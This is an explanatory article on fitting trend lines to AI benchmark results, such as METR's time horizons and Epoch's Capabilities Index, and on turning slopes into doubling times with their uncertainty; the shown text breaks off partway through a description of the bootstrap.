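# Fitting trends to AI benchmark performance against time or training compute

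## What does it mean to fit a trend to benchmark scores?

Fitting a trend to benchmark scores means finding the line or simple curve that passes closest to the test results of successive AI models, then reading the speed of progress from its slope. A claim such as "AI capability doubles every four months" comes from converting the slope of such a line into a length of time.

An AI model is the system under test, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as answering exam questions or labelling photographs. The benchmark score is the share of tasks the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. In the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in both 2010 and 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. In 2012 a neural network,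 AlexNet, mislabelled 16.4%.

The height of a point on the chart is one of these percentages, or a value that researchers derive from them. Its horizontal position is usually the release date, when the developer made the AI model available. It can instead be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers can use release dates to see how fast the field is improving, or compute to see how performance changes with larger training runs.

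Each point summarizes many test runs of one AI model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs an AI model six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all, inside a scaffold (software that gives the AI model tools and manages its steps). Changing the tasks or the scaffold can move the point. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to new testing software, and its result for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the AI model itself had not changed. A point therefore describes an AI model on a particular set of tasks in a particular setup, and any line fitted through the points depends on those tasks and that setup.

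### The three basic fits

In what follows, y is the measured quantity, t is time in years and C is training compute. The fitting procedure determines the intercept a, which is where the line starts, and the slope b, which is how steep it is.

The linear fit is y = a + bt. It assumes that y changes by the same amount each year, so a 15-point rise this year implies another 15-point rise next year, however high y already is.

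The log-linear fit, log y = a + bt, is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of y. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a fixed factor, so this fit assumes that y changes by the same percentage each year. y grows exponentially if the slope b is positive and decays exponentially if it is negative.

The log-log fit, also called a power law, is log y = a + b log C. It assumes that each doubling of training compute C multiplies y by the same factor, 2ᵇ. The equation does not include the date, so using it for AI models from different years assumes that two models with the same training compute will do equally well regardless of when they were trained, which is a strong assumption if training methods improve.

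Three invented AI models are enough to show how much depends on the choice of axis.

| AI model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score | Error rate | log₁₀ of the error rate in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | January 2024 | 10²³ | 60% | 40% | 1.60 |
| Q | January 2025 | 10²⁴ | 80% | 20% | 1.30 |
| R | January 2026 | 10²⁵ | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |

The same three test results can make progress seem to be slowing or steady, depending on how they are plotted. A plot of the benchmark scores against the date flattens, because the scores rose 20 points in the first year and only 10 in the second, so progress seems to be slowing. A plot of the logarithm of the error rate against the date is a straight line, log₁₀ y = 1.60 − 0.30t, where y is the error rate in percent and t is the number of years since January 2024. The error rate halves every year, so progress seems steady.

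The points also lie on a straight line when plotted against compute, with log₁₀ y = 1.60 − 0.30 log₁₀(C/10²³). The error rate halves for every tenfold increase in compute, or falls by about 19% per doubling. The points lie on a line here only because the invented compute figures grow by the same factor each year. If R had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the second halving would have required a hundredfold increase in compute instead of a tenfold one, and the line against compute would bend even though the line against dates stayed straight.

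The choice of axis matters most when someone extends the line. The best straight line through the three scores rises by 15 points a year and reaches about 107% in January 2027, which is impossible. The straight line through the logarithms of the error rates reaches an error rate of 5% on that date, or a score of 95%, which is possible. But three points are poor evidence that the error rate will keep halving, because an analyst can nearly always find some axis on which so few points look straight.

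Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. The step from 80% to 90% is half as large as the step from 60% to 80% if measured in percentage points, but the two are equal if measured by halvings of the error rate. The analyst chooses between these measures by choosing an axis, and more data can't settle that choice.

### Where the habit came from

Logarithmic axes were in use long before AI benchmarks. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore observed that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year, and the usual chart of Moore's law fits a straight line to the logarithm of component counts over time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* places METR's chart in the same tradition and notes that people tracked AI progress through test scores for years.

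A trend fitted to raw accuracy can show a slowdown even when underlying progress is steady, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink near the top. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Sarah Constantin first concluded from ImageNet accuracy that image recognition was slowing down. She then added a correction using the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that measure, ImageNet performance had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

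The size of that jump is less clear. AI Impacts measured AlexNet's improvement using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found that it equaled at most ten years of progress at the earlier pace on each measure. This is a weak test because the earlier pace was estimated from only two years of competition data.

Some trends stay curved even when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis. According to Constantin's figures, the best error rate on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% about five years later, then took more than a decade to reach 0.21%. The error rate roughly halved each time, but the second halving took longer, so the curve flattens on the logarithmic axis too.

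This work is now historical. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser's project at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, merged Constantin's collection with several others and is itself now an archive. People fitting trends still choose between a raw percentage and its logarithm, but they can also use two newer measures.

### What goes on the vertical axis

Percentages are the oldest choice and the easiest to read, but they don't support long trend lines. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and researchers then introduce a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old scores.

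*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task, and METR reads the horizon off a curve of the model's success rate against task length. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the AI model runs. METR finds that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

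The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Epoch AI estimates the scores for all models jointly. The units are arbitrary, and there is no maximum score. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

A single overall score can obscure differences in a model's performance across domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version.

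The time horizon and the ECI need different fits. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that held exactly, an AI model 10 points higher would have a horizon four times as long, and steady progress would make a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in minutes. Epoch therefore fits straight lines to the ECI, while METR fits an exponential to the time horizon, which is a straight line on a log axis. METR reports that an exponential fitted the horizons of AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date.

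A good fit of this kind does not show that equal steps on the axis are equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. In that analysis, difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart.

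### What people use the fits for

Fitted trends are most often used to state how fast AI performance is improving. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days among AI models released since 2024. Newer estimates are harder to get because AI models are becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

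Researchers also fit separate lines to two periods and compare the slopes. METR did this in its investigation of AI development inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's AI models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio compares points gained per year in the two periods, so it does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable. A ratio is the right measure to report on this scale, since Epoch AI describes the absolute slope of an ECI trend as meaningless and only relative changes in it as informative.

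The boldest use of a fitted trend is to extend it to predict when AI will reach a given threshold. METR did this in its original study for a time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours). Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that the trend at the time placed this threshold between late 2028 and early 2031.

In a more recent case, Epoch AI used data as of 1 September 2026 to fit a straight line to 13 "reasoning" AI models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each had set an ECI record when it came out. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 at the start of January 2027. Epoch also gives a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next record-setting AI model should fall nine times out of ten. For 1 January, that range runs from 166 to 176, a width equal to more than half a year's rise on the line. The upper edge of the interval crossed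 170 in August 2026, while the lower edge is still almost four points short of 170 when the projection ends.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The score matches the top of the band that Epoch projected for mid-November, which had a central estimate of 168. These comparisons are rough because Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the estimation method.

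## How are the slope and intercept found, and what do they say?

Epoch AI fits a line to its record-setting AI models, and METR fits one to the logarithms of its time horizons. Both use ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the vertical distance between a data point and the line, positive if the point lies above the line and negative if it lies below. Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative residuals can't cancel. It also gives large residuals more weight, since doubling a residual quadruples its contribution to the sum.

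### Deriving the line

Let xᵢ be the release date of one AI model, yᵢ its measured value, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models. For a line with intercept a and slope b, the residual at each point is yᵢ − a − bxᵢ.

Start with the intercept. For any given slope, sliding the line up or down changes every residual by the same amount, and the sum of squares is smallest when the residuals average zero. This happens when the line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), so

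a = ȳ − bx̄.

Now put that value of a back into the residual, which becomes (yᵢ − ȳ) − b(xᵢ − x̄). Squaring and adding up gives Syy − 2bSxy + b²Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)², Syy is the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)², and Sxy is the sum of the products (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). As b varies, this expression traces a parabola with its lowest point at

b = Sxy / Sxx.

Each point affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date. An AI model released years before the others therefore has a large effect on the slope, while one released exactly on the average date has none, however unusual its score.

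### Five AI models

The 50% time horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and x is the number of days since the release of GPT-4. The logarithm has base 2, so an increase of 1 in y means the time horizon doubles.

| AI model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | x (days) | y = log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 713 | 5.907 |
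| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 764 | 6.919 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 877 | 7.741 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 986 | 8.322 |

The averages are x̄ = 668 days and ȳ = 6.139. The rest of the calculation fits in one more table.

| AI model | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | (x − x̄)² | Product | Fitted y | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −668 | −4.332 | 446,224 | 2,893.7 | 1.72 | +0.09 |
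| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | −0.232 | 2,025 | −10.5 | 6.44 | −0.53 |
| o3 | 96 | 0.780 | 9,216 | 74.8 | 6.77 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 209 | 1.602 | 43,681 | 334.9 | 7.52 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 318 | 2.183 | 101,124 | 694.1 | 8.24 | +0.08 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 602,270 | 3,987.0 | | 0 |

The slope is 3,987.0 / 602,270 = 0.00662 doublings a day. The intercept is 6.139 − 0.00662 × 668 = 1.72, which corresponds to 2^1.72 = 3.3 minutes. GPT-4 alone accounts for 74% of Sxx, so it largely determines the slope, which rises to 0.0083 without it.

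These five AI models are a subset chosen for teaching, and METR fits its own trends to more models. The values are also slightly out of date. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the software wrongly penalized steep success curves until 3 March 2026. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, and both errors make a fitted trend steeper. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If all four 2025 values in the table were cut by the full 20% and GPT-4's value stayed the same, the slope would fall from 0.0066 to 0.0063.

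### Reading the slope

On a log axis, the slope is a growth rate. A slope of 0.00662 doublings a day means the horizon doubles about every 151 days. That is 2.42 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by 5.3.

The slope's value depends on the base of the logarithm and the unit of time. A line showing 5.3-fold yearly growth has a slope of 0.00459 a day in natural logarithms and 0.00199 a day in base 10. A reader who doesn't know the base can badly misjudge the growth rate. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives a slope of 0.000858 for the logarithm of training energy against release date. If the dates are in days, this means growth of 37% a year with natural logarithms or 106% with base 10.

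A natural-log slope multiplied by 100 is close to the percentage growth only when the slope is small. The daily slope of 0.00459 above means growth of about 0.46% a day. The same slope per year is 1.68, which means growth of 434% a year, not 168%.

The factor by which progress has sped up depends on whether growth factors or slopes are compared. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares growth of about 10 times a year on recent AI models with 3.3 times a year on METR's original trend, and describes the new pace as "twice as fast in log space". The ratio of the growth factors changes with the period chosen, from 3 over one year to 9 over two years (100 versus 11). The ratio of the slopes is 1.9 for any period and any base of the logarithm.

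### Reading the intercept

The intercept is the height of the line at time zero, and the analyst chooses time zero. If the five-model calculation counted days from 1 January 2025 instead of from GPT-4's release, the slope would stay at 0.00662 and the intercept would change from 1.72 to 6.08, which corresponds to 68 minutes. The two intercepts are equally correct because both lie on the same line.

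The intercept is useless as a description when time zero is far from the data. In the training-energy fit, the intercept is −14.9, with a standard error of 1.54. Dividing that standard error by the slope's standard error gives about 18,400 days, which suggests that the date axis starts some 50 years before the average AI model in the data. The intercept would then be the fitted training energy of a language model from around 1970. The line can still fit well over the years that have data.

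The level of the line affects when it reaches a given threshold. That date, counted from time zero, is (log₂ of the threshold − a) / b. The five-model line reaches a one-hour horizon at (5.907 − 1.717) / 0.00662 = 633 days, on 6 December 2024. If METR's tasks were easier than they should be and every measured horizon were twice its true length, the true line would have the same slope but be one doubling lower, and it would reach one hour 151 days later.

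So an error in level delays the forecast date by a fixed time, which is short if growth is fast. This is why METR could argue in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that its long-range conclusion would hold even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of 10. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which is a delay of just under two years at that paper's pace of one doubling every 207 days. The argument does assume that the slope is right.

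### Residuals and R-squared

The squared residuals of the five AI models add up to 0.364. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives the residual standard deviation, 0.35 doublings. The divisor is 3 rather than 5 because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers, a and b. (With only two AI models, the line would pass through both and the residuals would be zero however noisy the measurements were.)

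A typical AI model here lies within a factor of 1.3 of the line, since 2 to the power 0.35 is about 1.3. Dividing a residual by the slope converts it to time, so 0.35 doublings is 53 days of progress at the trend rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the largest residual. Its value on the line is 87 minutes, but METR measured 60, a shortfall of 0.53 doublings that puts it 80 days behind the trend.

R-squared is the share of the spread in y that the line accounts for, or 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by Syy. Here Syy is 26.76, so R-squared is 1 − 0.364/26.76 = 0.99. This is weaker evidence for the line than it seems, because almost anything that grows steadily for long enough has a large Syy and therefore a high R-squared. If five AI models with the same slope and scatter were released 30 days apart over four months, the expected growth would be small relative to the scatter, and R-squared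 would drop to about 0.52 even though the trend would be just as real.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) analysed a large collection of AI-related series by counting days from the start of each series, taking logarithms and fitting by least squares. Of the 12 fits they present, nine have an R-squared above 0.9, including those for patents granted, new industrial robots in China and new generative AI companies. They had first discarded every fit with an R-squared below 0.5, which raised that share, but the list still shows that such high values are common.

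A fit with a higher R-squared can still have a less certain slope. In the same table, the fit to private investment in generative AI has an R-squared of 0.91, but it uses only six yearly figures, and the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 7.9 to 20.1 months. METR's 80% time horizon has a lower R-squared, 0.88, but a narrower interval, 6.0 to 7.8 months, because the fit uses 32 AI models.

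R-squared is an even worse guide to forecasts. For example, suppose a quantity gains 4 doublings in its first year, then 3, 2 and 1 in the next three. Its growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its initial level, yet a straight line through the five base-2 logarithms (0, 4, 7, 9, 10) has an R-squared of 0.95. The line predicts a value of 13.5 for the following year. If the pattern continues, growth that year will be zero and the forecast will be too high by 3.5 doublings, a factor of about 11. A plot of the residuals shows the bend, because they are negative at both ends and positive in the middle.

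METR cites an R-squared of at least 0.96 for its exponential fit, but its finding that other curves fitted poorly is more useful evidence. Release dates also play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the estimation method does not create the exponential growth on the chart.

### What the fit takes for granted

The formulas return a slope and an intercept for any set of points. For the slope to be a good estimate and its usual margins of error to hold, four conditions should be roughly true: the trend is straight on the chosen axis, the errors have the same spread everywhere, the errors are independent of one another, and the x values are exact.

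Taking logarithms makes the spread roughly equal across models, which is a strong practical reason to do it. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The second interval is about 105 times as wide as the first in minutes, but both are 2.1 doublings wide. The intervals for the other three AI models are between 1.4 and 2.0 doublings wide.

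A fit in minutes would therefore depend almost entirely on the newest AI models. A 10% error is 32 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21 seconds for GPT-4, so when the errors are squared, the first counts more than 8,000 times as much as the second. An ordinary straight line fitted to the five horizons in minutes also gives GPT-4 a horizon of −32 minutes on its release date.

Regressing the logarithm of the data implicitly assumes that errors are multiplicative, meaning that each data point equals the line's value times an error. Being 50% too high therefore counts the same at 4 minutes and at 4 hours. A fit to the raw data assumes additive errors instead, so each point equals the line's value plus an error. *Longest weakly increasing subsequences of discrete random walks on the integers* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses both kinds of regression, states both assumptions.

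If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, the fitted line follows the median horizon when converted back to minutes, because half of the AI models should fall above the line and half below, and the conversion doesn't change their order. The mean is higher. For example, if one AI model has twice the horizon on the line and another has half, their errors cancel in logarithms, but their average in minutes is 1.25 times the line. With normally distributed errors, the mean is only about 3% above the line if the standard deviation is 0.35 doublings, which is small enough to ignore here, but 27% above it if the standard deviation is a full doubling.

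METR's data most clearly violate the assumption of independence. All the AI models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks are easy for their length, every horizon comes out too long. METR notes that these errors are highly correlated between AI models, and is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. The algebra supports this if the error is the same for every model. Adding the same amount to every y raises ȳ by that amount and leaves every y − ȳ unchanged, so the slope stays the same and the intercept rises by the amount added.

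Errors do not always affect all AI models equally, though. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 fell by 35% while those of newer AI models rose. The old suite's values for the same five AI models (5.4, 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes) give a slope of 0.0056 instead of 0.0066, a difference of about a sixth.

Errors in x matter less when x is a date, but release dates can be ambiguous. METR uses the day the developer first publicly announced the AI model. Epoch AI lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024, at least eight weeks later than the name suggests. The five-model line rises by 0.37 doublings in eight weeks, about as much as a typical residual. Random errors in dates also flatten the slope, but only slightly when the data cover a long period. Errors of about a month would flatten the five-model line by less than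 1%.

### Weighted and robust fits

If some points are much less certain than others, an analyst can multiply each squared residual by a weight, usually 1 divided by the variance of that point's error, so that precise measurements count for more in the sum. The training-energy analysis uses weighted least squares because the spread of the data grows in recent years. It also shows that a slope can be estimated precisely even when R-squared is low. The adjusted R-squared is 0.32, so release date leaves most of the variation unexplained, but with over 200 data points the slope is more than ten times its standard error.

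Weighting the data points makes little difference to the trend fitted to the time horizons. With weights based on the widths of METR's five intervals, the slope changes from 0.00662 to 0.00664. METR also found that weighted and ordinary fits gave similar results on its full data.

Robust fits reduce the influence of a few outliers that would pull an ordinary line towards them. One common robust fit, the Theil–Sen line, uses the median of the slopes between every pair of points. The five AI models form ten pairs, with slopes from 0.0053, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 0.0198, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out 51 days apart. The median is 0.0067, close to the least-squares slope.

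A robust fit makes sense when an outlier probably comes from a broken test run or a mistyped value. It is riskier when the outlier may be correct, because it would also play down the first evidence of a real change. In its original paper, METR found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and interpreted this as a possible sign of faster progress.

### Points per year on the ECI

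The same formulas apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index without any logarithm. On Epoch AI's page of September 2026, the line through the record-setting reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a second line, through 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, rises by 6 points a year.

These slopes are in points per year, not percentage growth. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year whether it starts from 140 or from 160, and "10% a year" would mean nothing because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The size of a point is also arbitrary, so if Epoch had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 100 points apart instead of 20, the same progress would be about 70 points a year. The reasoning line would still take about 17 months to cover the distance between those two models, and the ratio between the two slopes would still be a little over 2.

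Residuals on this scale are differences in points rather than ratios. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025, when the fitted line was at 152.4. The line rises 14 points a year, so the model was about eight weeks behind the trend.

The choice of time zero can change which of the two lines has the higher intercept. On 12 September 2024, the date of the first reasoning record-holder, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. If time zero were the start of 2023, the reasoning line would have the lower intercept, about 113 against 122, but only because it would extend back across 20 months when there were no reasoning AI models to measure.

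## How does a slope become a doubling or halving time, and how certain is it?

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling is the same rise, the logarithm of 2. The doubling time T is the time the fitted line takes to rise by that amount, so T is the logarithm of 2 divided by the slope b. Changing the base of the logarithm changes the formula but not T, as the slope of the five-model line shows.

| Logarithm | Doubling time | Five-model slope per day | Result |
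|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | ln 2 / b = 0.693 / b | 0.00459 | 151 days |
| Base 2 | 1 / b | 0.00662 | 151 days |
| Base 10 | log₁₀ 2 / b = 0.301 / b | 0.00199 | 151 days |

Mixing the rows is an easy mistake. For example, dividing 0.693 by the base-10 slope gives 348 days, which is 2.3 times the correct value.

A falling quantity such as an error rate has a negative slope b, and its halving time is −ln 2 / b when the line is fitted to natural logarithms. The line for the invented AI models P, Q and R was log₁₀ y = 1.60 − 0.30t, so their error rate halves every log₁₀ 2 / 0.30 = 0.301 / 0.30 = 1.0 years.

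The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate to get a doubling time works only for slow growth. The five-model line grows by 434% a year, so the shortcut gives 70/434 of a year, or 59 days, but the line's actual doubling time is 151 days.

### Growth per year

A quantity that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) each year. These are the annual growth factors for four of METR's doubling times.

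| Doubling time | AI models in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024, new task suite | 17-fold |
| 131 days | Released since 2023, new task suite | 6.9-fold |
| 196 days | Released since 2019, both suites combined | 3.6-fold |
| 207 days | Released 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 3.4-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so a difference of a few days changes that factor much more when growth is fast. Shortening the doubling time from 207 to 196 days barely changes the factor, but taking the same 11 days off the 89-day estimate would raise it from 17 to 26.

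When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR described progress under the new suite as 20% more rapid, which matches the drop of about 20% in doubling time. But the slope is 26% steeper, and the yearly growth factor rises by about half, from 4.6 to 6.9.

### Trends in points per year

A straight line fitted without logarithms has no fixed doubling time. If y rises by b points a year, it takes y/b years to double, which gets longer as y rises. At 14 points a year, an ECI of 130 would take 9.3 years to double and an ECI of 150 would take 10.7. These figures aren't meaningful, though, because the zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary.

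Falling trends have the same problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments, includes a test in which models predict an experiment's score. Their error, measured relative to the typical change between successive scores, has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. A steady fall of 0.05 a year has no single halving time.

Getting a doubling time from the ECI requires a second scale. Under Epoch's early rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This is close to METR's 131 days, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the rule of thumb came from comparing the ECI with time horizons.

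### The standard error of the slope

A doubling time is only as certain as the slope behind it. The least-squares slope Sxy/Sxx is a weighted sum of the y values, in which each yᵢ has the weight (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. If the errors in y are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to σ²/Sxx. The analyst doesn't know σ and uses the residual standard deviation s instead, so

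standard error of b = s / √Sxx.

For the five AI models, this is 0.348 / √602,270 = 0.00045 doublings a day.

Covering a longer period reduces the slope's standard error faster than adding AI models does. If releases are evenly spread and the scatter stays the same, covering twice the period with the same number of AI models halves the standard error. Halving it within the original period would take about four times as many AI models.

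Lecture slides from McGill University give the usual 95% interval for the slope as b plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of points. It is close to 2 for large samples but 3.18 for five points, because five points also give a poor estimate of the scatter. The half-width is therefore 3.18 × 0.00045 = 0.0014, and the interval runs from 0.0052 to 0.0080 doublings a day.

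According to course notes from Queen Mary University of London, the estimated slope is approximately normally distributed even if the y values are not. This approximation relies on many points contributing to the estimate. GPT-4 largely determines the five-model slope, so an unusual error in its measurement would directly affect the estimate.

### From the slope's interval to the doubling time's

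The simplest way to get an interval for the doubling time is to convert the two ends of the slope's interval. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) uses this method to turn a regression coefficient into a percentage change in working time. The method is valid for any function that only rises or only falls. The doubling time falls as the slope rises, so the upper end of the slope's interval gives the lower end of the doubling time's interval. Calculated from unrounded slopes, the five-model doubling time is 151 days, with a 95% interval of 124 to 193 days.

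The interval extends 27 days below the estimate and 42 days above it, although the slope's interval is symmetric. Lowering the slope by 0.0014 adds more days than raising it by 0.0014 removes, because the number of days is inversely proportional to the slope.

The delta method gives a symmetric interval by treating the curve 1/b as a straight line near the estimate. The derivative of 1/b is −1/b², so the standard error of T is approximately the standard error of b divided by b². That is 10.2 days here, and going 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an interval of 118 to 184 days. Both ends are too low, the lower by 6 days and the upper by 9.

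The delta method works well when the slope's interval is narrow relative to the slope, but it becomes unreliable as one end of the interval approaches zero. Refitting the line without the older AI models shows how quickly this happens.

| AI models in the fit | 95% interval for the slope (doublings a day) | Doubling time | Interval from the endpoints | Delta-method interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
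| All five | 0.0052 to 0.0080 | 151 days | 124 to 193 days | 118 to 184 days |
| The four from 2025 | 0.0015 to 0.0152 | 120 days | 66 to 687 days | 21 to 220 days |
| The newest three | −0.0008 to 0.0135 | 158 days | 74 days to no upper limit | −21 to 337 days |

With the newest three, the slope's interval includes zero. A slope of zero means the horizon never doubles, and a negative slope means it shrinks, so the doubling time has no upper limit. At a slope of −0.0008, the horizon would halve about every 1,200 days. The delta method instead gives the doubling time an upper limit of 337 days and a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a growing quantity.

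Those three AI models lie almost exactly on their line, with an R-squared of 0.99. But three points leave only one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval from the t distribution extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the slope, which is wide enough to include zero. This isn't evidence that progress has stopped, since a doubling time of 74 days is just as compatible with the data.

The width of an interval in days or months can also mislead readers about which trend is better known. In *TasteVal*, an AI model's compute multiplier is 0.07 if human experts need only 7% of its computing budget to match its result. *TasteVal* reports that this multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months, and every 3.0 months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The second interval is much narrower in months, but almost three times as wide in doublings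 a year, at 2.4 to 7.1 compared with 0.2 to 1.8 for the first. The recent growth could be anything from 5-fold to 133-fold a year, so the data show that it is fast but leave its rate very uncertain.

Some published doubling-time intervals instead extend further below the estimate than above it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Converting the ends of a symmetric slope interval cannot produce this shape. METR got the interval by resampling its tasks, which can give slopes that are not symmetric around the estimate.

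### What an "expected" doubling time means

When the slope is uncertain, the average doubling time is generally different from 1 divided by the best estimate of the slope. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to double once a year or three times a year. The average slope is two doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 6 months, but the average of the two possible doubling times, 12 and 4 months, is 8 months. Averaging the yearly growth factors, 2 and 8, gives 5, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.2 months. All three results come from the same uncertainty, so "the expected doubling time" is ambiguous unless the analyst says which quantity was averaged.

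The difference is small when the slope, b, is well estimated. The average of 1/b exceeds 1 over the average b by a fraction approximately equal to the squared relative standard error of b. For the five AI models, the relative standard error is 6.8%, so the difference is about 0.5%, or less than a day on an estimate of 151 days.

Strictly, the average doubling time may not exist. If the uncertainty about the slope follows a normal or t distribution, slopes very close to zero have some probability, and their doubling times are enormous. Positive slopes near zero can be divided into bands, such as 0.0001 to 0.0002 doublings a day, then 0.00005 to 0.0001, and so on towards zero. Each band is half as wide as the last, so it is about half as probable, but its doubling times are twice as long. Every band therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and infinitely many bands add an infinite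 amount. Negative slopes add an infinite amount in the other direction, so the average is undefined.

An analyst who averages simulated doubling times may not notice this. If the t distribution around the five-model slope describes the uncertainty, only about 1 in 3,000 simulated slopes falls below zero, and a short simulation would usually give a sensible-looking average. For the four AI models from 2025, 1.7% of simulated slopes fall below zero. A single slope very close to zero can then outweigh thousands of ordinary draws in the average, and a longer simulation doesn't fix this.

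Medians and percentiles are safer because they depend only on the order of the values. If half of the plausible slopes are above 0.00662, about half of the plausible doubling times are below 151 days. The 151-day estimate is best read as a median.

Converting slopes to doubling times before taking percentiles turns negative slopes into negative doubling times, which sort as the shortest when they should count as slower than any growth. Taking the percentiles of the slopes first and then converting them avoids this error. If the lower percentile is zero or negative, the doubling time has no upper limit.

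### Resampling the AI models

Analysts can also estimate the uncertainty without assuming a normal or t distribution. The bootstrap treats the observed AI models as a stand-in for the wider group that might have appeared on the chart:

1. Draw n AI models at random from the n in the data, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit a line to the resample and record its slope.
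3. Repeat this thousands of times.
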